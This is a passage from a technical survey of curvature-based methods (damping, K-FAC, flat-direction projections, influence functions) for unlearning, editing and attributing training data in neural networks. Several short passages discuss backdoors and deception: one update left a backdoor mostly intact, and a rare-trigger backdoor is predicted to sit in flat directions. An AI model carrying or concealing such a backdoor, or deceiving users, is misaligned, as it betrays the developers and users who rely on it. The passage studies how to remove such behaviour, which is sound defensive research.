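The penalty on distance can be read as a Bayesian prior. Suppose that before removing any data, we believe the change in the weights, δ, follows a Gaussian distribution centred on zero with variance 1/λ in every direction, so that λ is the prior's *precision*. Removing data means dividing out its likelihood, which multiplies the probability of δ by exp(gᵀδ) to first order. The remaining data contribute about exp(−½δᵀGδ), with G and g summed over examples, not averaged. The most probable δ is then (G + λI)⁻¹g, the damped update. Sampling methods draw δ from this kind of distribution instead of computing its peak.

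On this reading, the filter factor f_i = s_i/(s_i + λ) is the fraction by which the data reduce the variance in direction i, from 1/λ to 1/(s_i + λ). Damping therefore scales each component of the unregularized update by how much the data reduce its variance. In the worked example, λ = 10⁻³ corresponds to a prior standard deviation of about 32 in each direction. The unregularized third component of 1,000 would be more than 30 standard deviations from zero, and damping reduces it to 1.

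K-FADE's damping makes little sense as a prior. McKinney and colleagues used λ = 10⁻¹⁴ with curvature averaged over about two million Wikipedia tokens, so the prior's precision is about 2 × 10⁻⁸ and the typical change to the weights is about 7,000 in every direction. The weights of such a model are mostly far smaller than 1, so nobody would expect a change of that size.

The trust-region interpretation requires no beliefs about the weights. If we limit the length of the update, λ is the multiplier of that constraint, the rate at which gᵀδ − ½δᵀGδ would increase as we loosened the limit on ½‖δ‖². *Steering by Influence* uses this interpretation when it describes λ as controlling how far the weights may move. In the worked example, a limit of 10 gave λ ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴. Extending the limit to 11 would increase the objective by only about 0.3%, which is too little to justify a longer update if the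 linear approximation is already doubtful at that distance.

Penalizing distance is a sensible precaution in output suppression, because G and g describe the network only near its current weights. But the right penalty depends on how quickly that approximation fails, and λI penalizes all directions equally. It also gives squared distance the same weight however large the step, whereas cubic regularization increases that weight as the step grows.

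### Retraining as a random draw

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) defend the original question in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*. Training starts from random weights and processes the data in random batches, so the same data can produce many different models. They treat a trained model as one draw from a distribution and ask how that distribution changes when some of the data are missing.

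To answer this, they follow the effect of the removed data through training. Let r be the derivative of the current weights with respect to how far we have turned down the weight on the removed data. A gradient step of size η changes r to

r + η(g − Hr)

where H and g come from that step's batch and the current weights. With H and g held fixed, this is the same iteration as early-stopped gradient descent on Hδ = g. Training thus solves the linear system along the way, and a short run solves it only partly.

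Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that, over a long run with shrinking steps, r approaches H⁺g plus some vector in the null space of H, where H⁺ is the pseudo-inverse. The proof requires that the weights approach a local minimum quickly enough and that the nonzero eigenvalues there stay bounded away from zero. It does not require the loss to be convex or H to be invertible.

This is why they recommend the pseudo-inverse. The null-space vector depends on the history of the training run, so no formula based on the final weights can recover it, and they leave it out. Omitting it made little difference in their test on the concrete data, where the gradients of the predictions had almost no component in the null space.

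When Mlodozeniec and colleagues use EK-FAC, they first add damping λ equal to the weight decay. As in the certified removal of Guo and colleagues, this damping adds no bias, because the training loss contains the same penalty. Mlodozeniec and colleagues then discard eigenvalues below 10⁻⁴ times the largest in each layer, because rounding errors can turn an exact zero eigenvalue into a tiny number.

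The cutoff has a weaker justification, because the theorem supports dropping eigenvalues that are exactly zero but doesn't determine where to put the cutoff in a spectrum without a gap. On the concrete data the weight decay was 10⁻⁵, so the cutoff is larger than the weight decay in any layer whose largest eigenvalue exceeds 0.1. In such a layer, truncation removes all the directions in which weight decay supplies nearly all the curvature, so the principled damping has no effect where it would have mattered most.

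The distributional account also explains some of the failures that Basu and colleagues reported. Mlodozeniec and colleagues predicted the effects of removing single examples from the concrete data by differentiating through the training steps. Their predictions had almost no correlation with the results of individual retraining runs, but the correlation approached 90% when they averaged the results over hundreds of runs. Although they did not use influence functions for these predictions, the same noise between runs affects tests of influence functions.

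An additional test by Bae and colleagues points the same way. They trained the network further twice, once with the example and once without it, and took the difference, which cancels the effect of the extra training. On four datasets, influence estimates had correlations of 0.52 to 0.92 with this difference, compared with 0.05 to 0.44 for ordinary retraining from the trained weights. So a good part of the mismatch came from a noisy or contaminated measurement, and the original question may have been better than the 2022 paper suggested. (Roger Grosse is an author of both papers.)

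If retraining is treated as random, one still has to choose which feature of the resulting distribution to match. For the concrete network, the 10% of data subsets whose removal most changed the average prediction had only 8% overlap with the 10% whose removal most changed the variance. A developer who wants an unlearned model to resemble a retrained one would have to decide whether matching the average prediction is enough or whether the variance should match too.

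The account also requires the gradient of the removed data to have no null-space component, since otherwise r grows without bound as training continues. This requirement matters for output suppression because the forget gradient may well have such a component when G comes from the retain set alone, as in K-FADE. Weight decay also does not supply a value for λ when the aim is to suppress outputs rather than imitate retraining.

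### Damping while a network is learning

Sabanayagam and Lucey (2026), in *Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace*, show what damping does over a whole training run. They study networks of L linear layers that learn a target matrix, in an idealised setting where each singular value of the product of the layers evolves separately. Let σ be one of these singular values and μ its target. Under K-FAC with damping λ, it changes at the rate

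L(μ − σ) × σ^p/(σ^p + λ), with p = 2 − 2/L

The first factor is the rate without damping, and the second is the damping filter factor, with σ^p as the curvature. Components with σ^p well above λ therefore learn at nearly the undamped rate, while those with smaller σ^p learn slowly, as they would under plain gradient descent. With four layers and λ = 10⁻³, the threshold between the two is at σ = 0.01.

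The same formula also applies to a component the network should lose, where μ = 0. Without damping, the component decays exponentially. With the damping above, shrinking it from 0.01 to 0.001 takes about ten times as long, because as the component shrinks, so does the curvature, which lowers the filter factor. Sabanayagam and Lucey conclude that parameters people associate with numerical stability "also shape learning bias".

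In this setting, damping changes the order and pace of learning but not the final solution, because the target matrix is the only minimum. An unlearning method that takes one step, or four, stops long before it converges, so its result depends more on the pace. These networks are linear and learn a matrix, and no one has shown that a language model loses a behaviour in the same way.

### The scale of the weights

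The penalty λ‖δ‖² penalizes a unit change equally in every weight. That is hard to defend, because networks can compute the same function with weights of very different sizes. In a ReLU network, the rescaling described earlier works with any positive factor, which can differ for each hidden unit, as *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) explains. Zephyr-7B does not use ReLU, but its feed-forward layers allow a similar rescaling. Each layer multiplies two sets of hidden values together, so we can scale up the matrix that produces one set and scale down the output matrix to match.

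If we multiply a weight by a, its gradient component shrinks by a factor of a and its curvature by a². When each eigenvector corresponds to a single weight, the damped update for this weight, converted back to the original units, is

g_i/(s_i + a²λ)

so rescaling the weight has the same effect as changing its damping from λ to a²λ.

In the worked example, damping with λ = 10⁻³ gives an update of about (1, 9.1, 1). A second network can compute the same function with a third weight ten times smaller if a larger weight elsewhere compensates. Suppose the update leaves that larger weight frozen. The third weight's effective damping is then 10⁻⁵, and the update in the original units is about (1, 9.1, 91), so the third component now dominates. Without regularization, both networks would get the same update in those units.

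*The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) notes that this kind of rescaling has also undermined attempts to use the Hessian to measure how broad a minimum is. Because of this rescaling, the damping term λI expresses a prior about one particular parameterization of the network, which few developers would have an opinion about.

Damping's dependence on the scale of the weights is partly defensible when the target is retraining, because gradient descent and weight decay depend on that scale too. Weight decay favours units whose incoming and outgoing weights have equal norms, so rescaling a unit generally moves the network away from the minimum of its training loss. Damping equal to the weight decay therefore uses the same scale as training did, but a λ chosen for output suppression has no such basis. Penalising the relative change in each weight would remove the dependence on scale, but this is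 also a prior, and an odd one, because it almost freezes any weight near zero.

### Whether the developer asked that question

An update can match the PBRF closely and still leave the behaviour in place. Bae and colleagues found that stronger damping reduced both the linearization error and the solver error but widened the proximity gap. When λ is very large, the PBRF leaves the weights almost unchanged, and the damped update matches it almost perfectly, so agreement with the PBRF cannot show that λ is too large. This limits the evaluation in *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026), which studies the removal of groups of examples and uses the PBRF rather than retraining as its reference. Such a test can check the linear approximation but not the choice of regularizer.

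Mahdavi and colleagues' heavily regularized update left the backdoor mostly intact. Even if the update had exactly solved some penalised problem, that problem would have been the wrong one for a developer who wanted the backdoor removed.

The penalised problem may also have no solution when the removal is large. In a three-layer network, the outputs can grow with the cube of the weights, but the penalty grows only with the square of the distance. If moving in some direction raises the forget loss this fast without changing the outputs on the retain set, the objective falls without limit and no θ minimizes it. Bae and colleagues found that the linearization error rose sharply as they removed a larger share of the training data, though they did not report this problem.

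The strong form of the view, that "what was removed" has meaning only relative to the regularizer, goes too far. It is true of the formula, because no single update is correct for every λ. But a developer can run the updated model and measure what it still does without reference to λ. In data attribution, Wang, Deng and colleagues used retrained models to evaluate different values of λ, and some did far better than others. That could not happen if each λ simply defined a different question.

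## The view that the choice of directions decides what is removed

Classical truncation keeps the update's components in the steep directions and discards those in the flat directions, which are expected to be mostly amplified noise. Several recent editing methods do the reverse and change the weights only in the flat directions.

In the worked example, the eigenvalues are 1, 10⁻² and 10⁻⁶, and g = (1, 0.1, 0.001). Truncation with a threshold of 10⁻³ gives (1, 10, 0). Projecting the gradient onto the directions below the same threshold gives (0, 0, 0.001). The two updates are perpendicular, although both use the same g, G and threshold. On the view discussed here, the choice of directions largely determines what an update removes, and the forget set matters less.

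The usual objection to flat directions does not apply to a projection, because a projection does not divide by the eigenvalues and an error in g_i enters the update at its original size. Truncation does divide by them, so it has to avoid small ones. A projection is in effect damping with a sharp cutoff, where the smooth factor λ/(s_i + λ) is replaced by 1 for eigenvalues s_i below the threshold and 0 for those above it.

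### Removing memorised text without a forget set

The clearest support for this view comes from an edit that uses no forget gradient. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, wanted to stop a language model from reciting its training text. They took OLMo-2 7B, an open model with public training data, and ran about 20 million tokens of similar text through it. From this they computed K-FAC's two factors for the model's feed-forward matrices, A from each matrix's inputs and S from the gradients at its outputs.

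Let S have eigenvectors u_i with eigenvalues p_i, and let A have eigenvectors v_j with eigenvalues q_j. Any weight matrix W can be written as

W = Σ c_ij u_i v_jᵀ, with c_ij = u_iᵀWv_j

Each u_i v_jᵀ is a direction in weight space with K-FAC curvature p_i q_j. Merullo and colleagues sorted the terms by curvature, kept the steepest ones until they accounted for 60% of the total, and deleted the rest. They did this to two of the three feed-forward matrices in layers 23 to 25 of a 32-layer network. This changes the weights by −c_ij in the flat directions and by zero in the steep ones.

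Keeping 60% of the curvature is very different from keeping 60% of the directions. In the worked example, the first direction has 99% of the curvature, so keeping 60% of the curvature would delete the other two directions.

The main test used 500 memorised passages. Given 64 tokens of a passage, the original model reproduced the next 48 exactly in 99.9% of cases, and the edited model did so in 3.4%. For famous historical quotations, the rate fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. Merullo and colleagues compared the edit with BalancedSubnet, which uses a forget set of memorised passages to learn which individual weights to switch off. BalancedSubnet reduced recitation of similar passages to 6.0%, but the model still completed 60.0% of the quotations. The edit without a forget set therefore removed a broader range of memorised text.

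It also affected abilities that nobody had targeted:

| Kind of task | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Exact recitation | 3–16% |

In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original model but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. It kept 40% of its score on a test of multi-step arithmetic, so the loss can be larger than the range in the table.

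A task's place in this order could be partly predicted from the model's internal activity. At the input to layer 22, the flattest half of the directions responded 23% more strongly to memorised text than to ordinary text, while the steepest tenth responded 26% more strongly to ordinary text. In the edited layers, arithmetic problems resembled memorised text in this respect, and logic problems resembled ordinary text.

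The data influenced this edit more than the absence of a forget set suggests. Merullo and colleagues used a separate set of memorised passages to decide which layers to edit. In the same search, they tried thresholds from 60% to 90% and chose the most severe. The edit also raised perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by 20%.

The curvature's contribution is also unclear. Merullo and colleagues tried deleting the smallest singular components of the weight matrices instead, which ranks the directions without data. On the 7B model this did about as well, leaving 3.0% of the passages and 17.5% of the quotations. They suggest that a matrix's largest singular directions may line up with its most common inputs, in which case the two methods would delete similar things, but they did not test this directly.

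Curvature had a clearer advantage in two other tests. On a model with one billion weights, recitation of the quotations fell to 27.7% with curvature and 39.6% with singular components. Merullo and colleagues also trained an image classifier with random labels on 10% of its training images, which it could learn only by memorising them. Both edits cut its use of the memorised wrong labels from 81.6% to 3.5%. After the curvature edit, the classifier gave the true label for 66.5% of those images, against 58.9% after the other edit, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%.

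Merullo and colleagues expect some of the memorised text to return after further training, and they do not claim to have erased it. Changing the position of the prompt doubled the average length of text that the edited model recited exactly, from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens.

### Training only in flat directions

*CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same division of the spectrum to change facts in a language model. It minimises the loss on the new facts while limiting how far the outputs move on a sample of reference text. As in the PBRF, this movement is measured with a Bregman divergence.

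CrispEdit computes K-FAC's factors on Wikipedia text and finds the directions of highest curvature that together account for a fraction γ of the total. At every training step, it deletes the gradient's components in those directions. It therefore trains new values only in the remaining directions, where Merullo and colleagues deleted the existing weights.

K-FAC seems accurate enough for this purpose, at least in a small network. Ikram and colleagues took a classifier of handwritten digits and trained it on pictures of clothing, using several curvature estimates to preserve its accuracy on digits. The exact Hessian gave the best trade-off between old and new accuracy. The Gauss-Newton matrix came close, and K-FAC and EK-FAC followed it reasonably well.

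To see the effect of the threshold, they inserted 3,000 facts into Llama-3-8B-Instruct at several values of γ, keeping the facts and the loss the same each time. ZsRE and CounterFact are standard collections of facts for such tests, and GSM8K is a benchmark of school mathematics problems on which the original model scored 73.5%.

| γ | ZsRE edits that succeeded | GSM8K after ZsRE edits | CounterFact edits that succeeded | GSM8K after CounterFact edits |
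|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 77.4% | 77.5% | 45.5% | 43.5% |
| 0.7 | 80.5% | 76.0% | 75.7% | 72.5% |
| 0.9 | 71.2% | 73.0% | 79.4% | 76.5% |
| 0.99 | 37.8% | 73.0% | 51.6% | 76.5% |

Ikram and colleagues' claim that the method is robust to γ is fair for the abilities they wanted to preserve, apart from CounterFact at γ = 0.5. They scored only 200 problems per benchmark, so differences of three or four points mean little. However, the success of the ZsRE edits fell by more than half between γ = 0.7 and γ = 0.99, although only the threshold changed. The best value of γ also differed between the two sets of facts. The CounterFact edits probably failed at γ = 0.5 for another reason: the model had to generate its answers freely, and training had damaged its general ability to answer.

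### Product and factor-wise thresholds

Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *CurvDelta*, apply a similar restriction to unlearning, as well as to teaching a model new skills. CrispEdit compares the product p_i q_j with one threshold. CurvDelta sets a separate threshold for each factor, so a direction is available only if it is flat in both. The weight change is

ΔW = P_S M P_A

where M is a matrix that the program trains freely, P_S removes the leading eigenvectors of S, and P_A removes those of A.

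The two rules allow different updates even with the same limit on curvature. Let S have eigenvalues 10 and 0.1, and let A have eigenvalues 10, 0.1 and 0.0001. If CurvDelta removes the leading eigenvector of each factor, the remaining directions have curvatures of 0.01 and 0.00001. A product threshold of 0.01 would also allow the direction with curvature 10 × 0.0001 = 0.001, which CurvDelta excludes even though it is ten times flatter than one it permits. Xiao and colleagues accept this loss because their rule needs only the leading eigenvectors. In one test, CurvDelta took 1,004 seconds and CrispEdit took 2,482.

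The rule also gives a simple bound on the damage to retained outputs. Let κ be the largest curvature among a layer's permitted directions. Then δᵀGδ for that layer is at most κ times the squared length of ΔW. Halving this and adding up the layers gives

KL divergence on the retain set ≤ ½Σκ_l‖ΔW_l‖²

This holds if the KL divergence is exactly quadratic and K-FAC is exactly right. Xiao and colleagues checked it on CurvLoRA, a version that trains two thin matrices per layer instead of a full one. Across nine settings, the measured divergence was between about 2,400 and one million times the upper bound. A difference in scale might explain part of that, but K-FAC's own estimate of the divergence, which should match the measurement, was also too small, by factors ranging from about 800,000 to 25 million. The bound is therefore not guaranteed to hold for a real model. Raising the threshold γ from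 0.5 to 0.9 still reduced the measured divergence as expected, from 0.074 to 0.041 at the highest learning rate.

An ablation on TOFU gives more direct evidence that the directions matter. Xiao and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B to forget 10% of the fictitious authors, restricting training to a subspace of flat, steep or random directions. With flat directions, the model forgot more as the learning rate rose, without losing general ability. With steep or random directions, it forgot less, and at the highest learning rate it also lost general ability. Because the three subspaces had equal dimension, the benefit of the flat one does not come simply from having fewer directions.

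The exact position of the threshold mattered less. General ability stayed about the same between γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. Larger values of γ usually made the forgotten answers less probable, even though they restricted the update to fewer directions.

### What the loss still decides

The TOFU results also show how much of the outcome the choice of flat directions leaves undetermined. Xiao and colleagues combined CurvDelta with three unlearning losses. GradDiff raises the loss on the forget set without limit while training on the retain set. NPO and SimNPO use bounded losses that weaken as the unwanted answers become improbable. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B with 10% of the authors removed. Forget quality is again the p-value of the comparison with a retrained model, given here as a base-10 logarithm, so values near zero are best. The retrained model's utility is 64.6.

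| Loss | Forget quality, ordinary fine-tuning | Forget quality, CurvDelta | Utility, ordinary fine-tuning | Utility, CurvDelta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | −23.0 | −228.7 | 0.0 | 65.5 |
| NPO | −1.0 | −1.6 | 57.2 | 63.7 |
| SimNPO | −1.4 | −1.1 | 38.9 | 63.2 |

With CurvDelta, utility stays within 1.5 points of the retrained model's under every loss, but forget quality ranges from close to the retrained model to very far from it. GradDiff drove the probability of the forgotten answers to zero, while a retrained model still gives them about 11%. Xiao and colleagues searched over several thresholds, so the subspaces in the three rows may not be identical, but small differences in γ can hardly explain a gap of 227 orders of magnitude. In this experiment, the restriction to flat directions mostly protected what the model kept, and the loss determined how far the removal went.

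The protection was weaker on MUSE, a benchmark that includes unlearning the text of real books. With SimNPO, CurvDelta reduced the score for verbatim recitation from 99.7 to 11.6, slightly below the retrained model's 14.2. But the score for knowledge the model was supposed to keep fell from 69.1 to 55.8, compared with 68.6 for the retrained model.

The choice of directions also has no effect unless the update stays within them. CrispEdit projects the gradient and then passes it to Adam, an optimizer that rescales each weight's entry separately, which can move the update out of the chosen subspace. Entry-by-entry clipping depends on coordinates in the same way. CurvDelta projects the weight change itself. In the test on Llama-3.2-3B, the KL divergence on the retain set was 0.15 for CurvDelta, 0.62 for ordinary fine-tuning and 0.75 for CrispEdit, but the methods also differ in other ways. When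 Xiao and colleagues changed only the point at which they applied the projection, forget quality improved from −0.68 to −0.19, though neither value is evidence of a difference from retraining.

### Choosing the reference data means choosing the metric

All these methods need data to decide which directions are flat. In *Moir*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue that the choice of data has received too little attention. They study MEMIT and AlphaEdit, two fact-insertion methods that use only K-FAC's input factor A, usually computed from Wikipedia. MEMIT penalises changes in directions that are active according to A, and AlphaEdit confines the update to the null space of A.

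The output factor S is missing for a good reason. Let the columns of K be the layer's inputs for the new facts, and let the columns of R be the output changes that would insert them. We want the ΔW with the smallest K-FAC curvature cost that satisfies ΔWK = R. The method of Lagrange multipliers gives SΔWA = NKᵀ for some matrix N, so ΔW = (S⁻¹N)KᵀA⁻¹. The constraint then determines S⁻¹N as a whole, whatever S is:

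ΔW = R(KᵀA⁻¹K)⁻¹KᵀA⁻¹

The reference data thus affect the edit only through A. Kwon and colleagues describe the choice of data as the choice of a metric, because A determines which weight changes count as large.

The wrong metric can do harm even when the edit inserts the new fact perfectly. Suppose a layer has two input directions, one active in prose and one active in arithmetic, and the new fact has the input k = (1, 0.1). The arithmetic direction is almost inactive on Wikipedia text, so let A be diagonal with entries 1 and 0.0001. The formula then gives a ΔW that changes the output for a pure arithmetic input (0, 1) by 9.9 times the change intended for the new fact. If the reference data use both directions equally, so that A is the identity, the edit inserts the fact just as well but changes the arithmetic output by only 0.1 times the intended change.

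Kwon and colleagues propose Moir, a method in which the model generates its own reference text by continuing each passage from one random token. After 20,000 facts were inserted with the same editing rule, AlphaEdit, Qwen3-8B scored 79.9% on GSM8K with this reference text and 10.9% with Wikipedia.

Topic coverage is probably not the whole explanation. In another test, with 2,000 facts inserted into OLMo-2 using MEMIT, they compared the standard Wikipedia sample with two others:

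| Reference data | GSM8K | HumanEval (writing code) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Wikipedia sample | 35.2% | 14.0% |
| Wikipedia subset of the Dolma collection | 37.8% | 23.2% |
| OLMo-2's full pretraining mixture | 48.5% | 23.8% |

Most of the gain for mathematics came from the broader mixture, but nearly all of the gain for code came from switching to another collection of Wikipedia text, so the gain for code is hard to attribute to missing code.

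The cancellation of S also requires an exact target for every output of the layer. An unlearning loss supplies a gradient V instead of a target, and K-FADE computes S⁻¹VA⁻¹, which depends on both S and A. The broader argument still applies to K-FADE, CrispEdit and CurvDelta. The reference data determine how the directions are ranked, and a threshold only divides that ranking.

The amount of data seems to matter less than the kind. CrispEdit preserved general abilities with as few as 100 reference samples, and CurvLoRA worked about equally well with retain sets that ranged from a quarter to four times the size of the forget set.

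### Steep for one example, flat on average

Earlier research associated memorisation with high curvature, whereas Merullo and colleagues associated it with low curvature. They explain the difference by averaging. A memorised passage depends on precisely set weights, so its own loss rises steeply if those weights move. But other passages depend on other directions, and a curvature matrix averages over all passages, so the steep rise for one passage adds little to the average.

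Suppose there are 1,000 examples. Each has a private direction with curvature 100 for that example and zero for the others, and all of them use one shared direction with curvature 1 for each. The averaged matrix has curvature 0.1 along every private direction and 1 along the shared one. A private direction therefore has a hundred times the curvature of the shared one for its own example, but only a tenth of it on average. Averaging dilutes the private curvature but can't cancel it, because Gauss-Newton curvature is never negative, although Merullo and colleagues write that the private directions "largely cancel in the average".

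The same dilution makes influence functions depend on flat directions. For the Fisher matrix, an example's curvature in a direction is roughly the square of its gradient component there. The example's gradient would then be about 10 along its private direction and 1 along the shared one. Dividing by the averaged curvatures of 0.1 and 1 gives an update of 100 along the private direction and 1 along the shared one. Dropping directions with curvature below 0.5 would remove nearly everything specific to that example from the update.

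This fits the experiment described earlier, in which Wang, Nguyen and colleagues found that influence functions predicted the results of retraining less well when restricted to the steeper directions. They also tracked the calculation for one test image from each of two datasets. The steep components settled first, and the predictions kept improving as the solver computed the flatter ones.

This result is compatible with that of Merullo and colleagues, who got good results by keeping only the steep components of the weights. Their update therefore lay entirely in the flat directions, whereas Wang, Nguyen and colleagues kept the steep components of the update itself. Both experiments indicate that the flat directions hold much of what a network learned from particular examples.

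The attribution experiment counts against choosing one end of the spectrum when the aim is to match a retrained model. Every subspace it tested included the steepest directions, and the widest did best. It did not test the flat directions alone, so it does not support discarding the steep ones, as CrispEdit and CurvDelta do. A model that never saw the forget set may also differ from the original model in shared directions. This matters less for output suppression, where leaving the shared directions alone is part of the aim.

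The methods also compute G from different data. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues used all the training data, so a removed example contributes some curvature to its private direction. CurvDelta uses the retain set, where that direction may have no curvature. Merullo and colleagues used a small sample of training text, which would contain few of the memorised passages, so their case is probably closer to CurvDelta's.

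The classical theory may still be right about noise. If the forget gradient comes from a handful of examples, its components in flat directions may be mostly sampling error, as they are when the Picard condition fails. Eigenvalues also do not distinguish directions needed for one rare passage from directions that are not needed at all. Merullo and colleagues could remove both kinds because they wanted to remove all the memorised text. A developer who wants to remove only one passage needs a forget gradient to distinguish it from the rest.

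### Where behaviours lie in the spectrum

So far, researchers have determined for only a few behaviours whether they depend more on flat or steep directions. In OLMo-2, exact recitation depends most on the flat directions. Factual recall also depends on them, more so for rarer facts. Merullo and colleagues found that accuracy on frequent relations, such as a country's largest city, changed by only a few points, while accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78%, as expected from averaging. Logical reasoning and answering questions about a supplied text depend mainly on the steep directions.

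Arithmetic is harder to explain, because calculations are not rare in training text. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised many sums, or that exact calculation may need precise directions that few other tasks use. Even when an ability depends on flat directions, changes in those directions do not always damage it. CrispEdit trained 3,000 new facts into flat directions, and GSM8K scores held up at all but one of the settings in the table above. Deleting every flat component of a matrix changes it far more than training in those directions for a few steps.

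These placements come mainly from one model and three of its later layers, and they may depend on how the model was trained. In the image classifiers, stronger weight decay usually separated memorised images from ordinary ones more sharply, so a model trained with little weight decay might have no clear point at which to set a threshold.

None of these experiments tested for deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The averaging argument suggests where in the spectrum they might fall. A backdoor with a rare trigger should resemble a memorised passage and fall among the flat directions. Sycophancy probably affects many conversations, so it should look steep if G is computed from conversations. It could look flat if G is computed from Wikipedia, because the articles are not exchanges with a user. A CrispEdit-style projection would then prevent the removal of sycophancy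 in the first case and permit it in the second, even with the same model and the same γ. Before editing, a developer could repeat the activation measurement of Merullo and colleagues on prompts that do and do not elicit the behaviour, to see which end of the spectrum it uses for a given choice of reference data.

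## The view that the inverse should be avoided

Every method described so far estimates a curvature matrix and then has to deal with its small eigenvalues. Kreer and colleagues prefer not to invert the matrix, because a deep network's Hessian usually has no inverse and so the quantity that damping stabilises is not well defined. In *Revisit, Extend, and Enhance Hessian-Free Influence Functions* (2026), Yang, Yue and colleagues add that it is hard to tell how wrong an approximate inverse is when the loss is non-convex.

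Instead of inverting the curvature, researchers have tried sampling weights near the trained ones, following the steps of training, and ignoring curvature. Most of the evidence comes from data attribution, which traces a model's outputs to its training examples. Researchers usually test an attribution method by retraining the model on many random subsets of the data and computing the rank correlation between the outputs the method predicts and the actual outputs. This correlation, called the *linear datamodeling score*, is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for guessing.

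### Sampling near the trained weights

The *local Bayesian influence function* (BIF) estimates how an average over many nearby settings of the weights, instead of the single best setting, would change if one example counted for less. Kreer and colleagues define a probability distribution over weights w:

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβL(w) − ½γ‖w − w*‖²)

Here L is the mean training loss, n the number of examples and w* the trained weights. The number β sets how much the loss counts, and γ sets how tightly the distribution stays around w*. The influence of training example i on a measurement φ, such as the loss on a test question, is

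BIF(i, φ) = −Cov(ℓ_i(w), φ(w))

where ℓ_i is the example's loss and the covariance is over w drawn from p.

Giving example i a little extra weight b multiplies the probability of each w by exp(−bℓ_i(w)). Differentiating the average of φ with respect to b then gives −(E[φℓ_i] − E[φ]E[ℓ_i]), which is minus the covariance of φ and ℓ_i. If two losses tend to rise and fall together as the network's weights vary, training on one example should lower the loss on the other.

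To draw samples, a program starts at w* and repeats a noisy gradient step:

w ← w − (ε/2)[nβ∇L_B(w) + γ(w − w*)] + noise

L_B is the mean loss on a random batch, and the noise has variance ε in each weight. The program records the losses of interest at every step and computes their covariances at the end. This works for any differentiable network, whereas EK-FAC applies only to linear and convolutional layers.

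The main comparison of BIF with EK-FAC used a CIFAR-10 classifier with two million weights. The two methods scored about the same, with BIF slightly better on small amounts of data and EK-FAC on large amounts. Both beat a method that ignores curvature. EK-FAC was about five times faster than BIF.

BIF did worse on a language model. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M on Wikipedia text, and BIF's best score in a wide search over settings was 0.110, against 0.221 for EK-FAC and 0.198 for the method without curvature. They blame the difficulty of sampling and expect better samplers to close the gap. On the largest Pythia models they timed, BIF was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC, but they did not check its accuracy there because retraining would have taken too much compute. The timing used only 18 queries, and EK-FAC's large initial computation matters less with more queries.

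### Following the training steps

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, differentiate through the whole training run. They fix the initial weights and the order of the data, so the final model depends only on how much each example counts. They then apply the chain rule backwards through every training step to get the exact derivative of an output with respect to those amounts. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, though their own work improves the inverse, acknowledge that this method does not require training to have converged.

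When Ilyas and Engstrom dropped random 1% subsets of CIFAR-10, MAGIC's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the actual losses, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a small language model fine-tuned on instructions, the correlation was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. The test favours MAGIC somewhat, because it uses the results of one particular run, while the other methods predict an average over runs.

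MAGIC requires training to be "smooth", meaning that a small change in an example's weight must not change the derivative much. This is close to Hadamard's stability condition, applied to the training run instead of a linear system. Ilyas and Engstrom say that many standard training routines need changes to meet it.

Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) show in *MathaMAGICal* that differentiating through training can fail without that stability. They trained a language model with 86 million weights on web text and arithmetic, then differentiated through all 30,518 steps. The derivative grew by 0.4–0.5% per step, a rate that would multiply it by more than 10⁵² over the run. Of the resulting scores, 44.7% were not finite numbers. Clipping the derivative made every score finite, but the datamodeling scores in two runs were only 0.17 and 0.22, close to chance.

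Negative curvature would explain the growth, because a gradient step of size η multiplies an earlier change in direction i by 1 − ηs_i, which is greater than 1 when s_i is negative. The negative eigenvalues that make a Hessian hard to damp can therefore also make a training run hard to differentiate.

Lee and colleagues had much more success with short stretches of training. In a model with 152 million weights, four stretches of 100 steps gave scores of 0.86 to 0.99. But the rankings of individual blocks of training text did not carry over to runs with other seeds, batch sizes or optimizers, where the correlation was at most 0.09. An update based on such a ranking might match only one hypothetical retrained model.

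A less resource-intensive method, SOURCE, keeps only a few checkpoints. Bae, Lin and colleagues introduced it in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024). They divide training into segments and treat the average gradient and curvature as constant within each. With six checkpoints, SOURCE predicted the results of retraining better than influence functions did on most of their tasks. Its advantage was clearest when training had stopped early or had used two datasets in sequence.

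Ma and Nyarko (2025), in *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference*, instead simulate a little extra training from the final weights. They run T gradient steps with one example weighted slightly more, run another T from the same starting point with it weighted slightly less, and compare the two models. On a digit classifier with 110,000 weights, the datamodeling score was 0.49, comparable to the best existing methods. The correlation with the effect of removing single examples was only 0.022, but this also matched or exceeded the other methods, so the low value reflects the difficulty of the test more than the quality of the method.

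### Replacing the inverse by the identity

The simplest substitute for G⁻¹ is the identity matrix, which makes an example's influence the inner product of its gradient with the gradient of the test loss. Yang and colleagues tested this on five image datasets with many wrong labels. They removed the 5% of training images that each method scored as most harmful, then retrained.

| Method used to choose the images | Average accuracy after retraining |
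|---|---|
| No images removed | 80.90% |
| EK-FAC | 81.26% |
| LiSSA | 82.05% |
| Identity | 82.27% |
| Identity, averaged over five randomly perturbed models | 82.93% |

On one dataset, the identity method was more than 800 times faster than EK-FAC. But the task was finding bad labels, which, as Yang and colleagues say, mostly requires the sign of an example's influence. An unlearning update also requires the right proportions between directions, which this experiment did not test.

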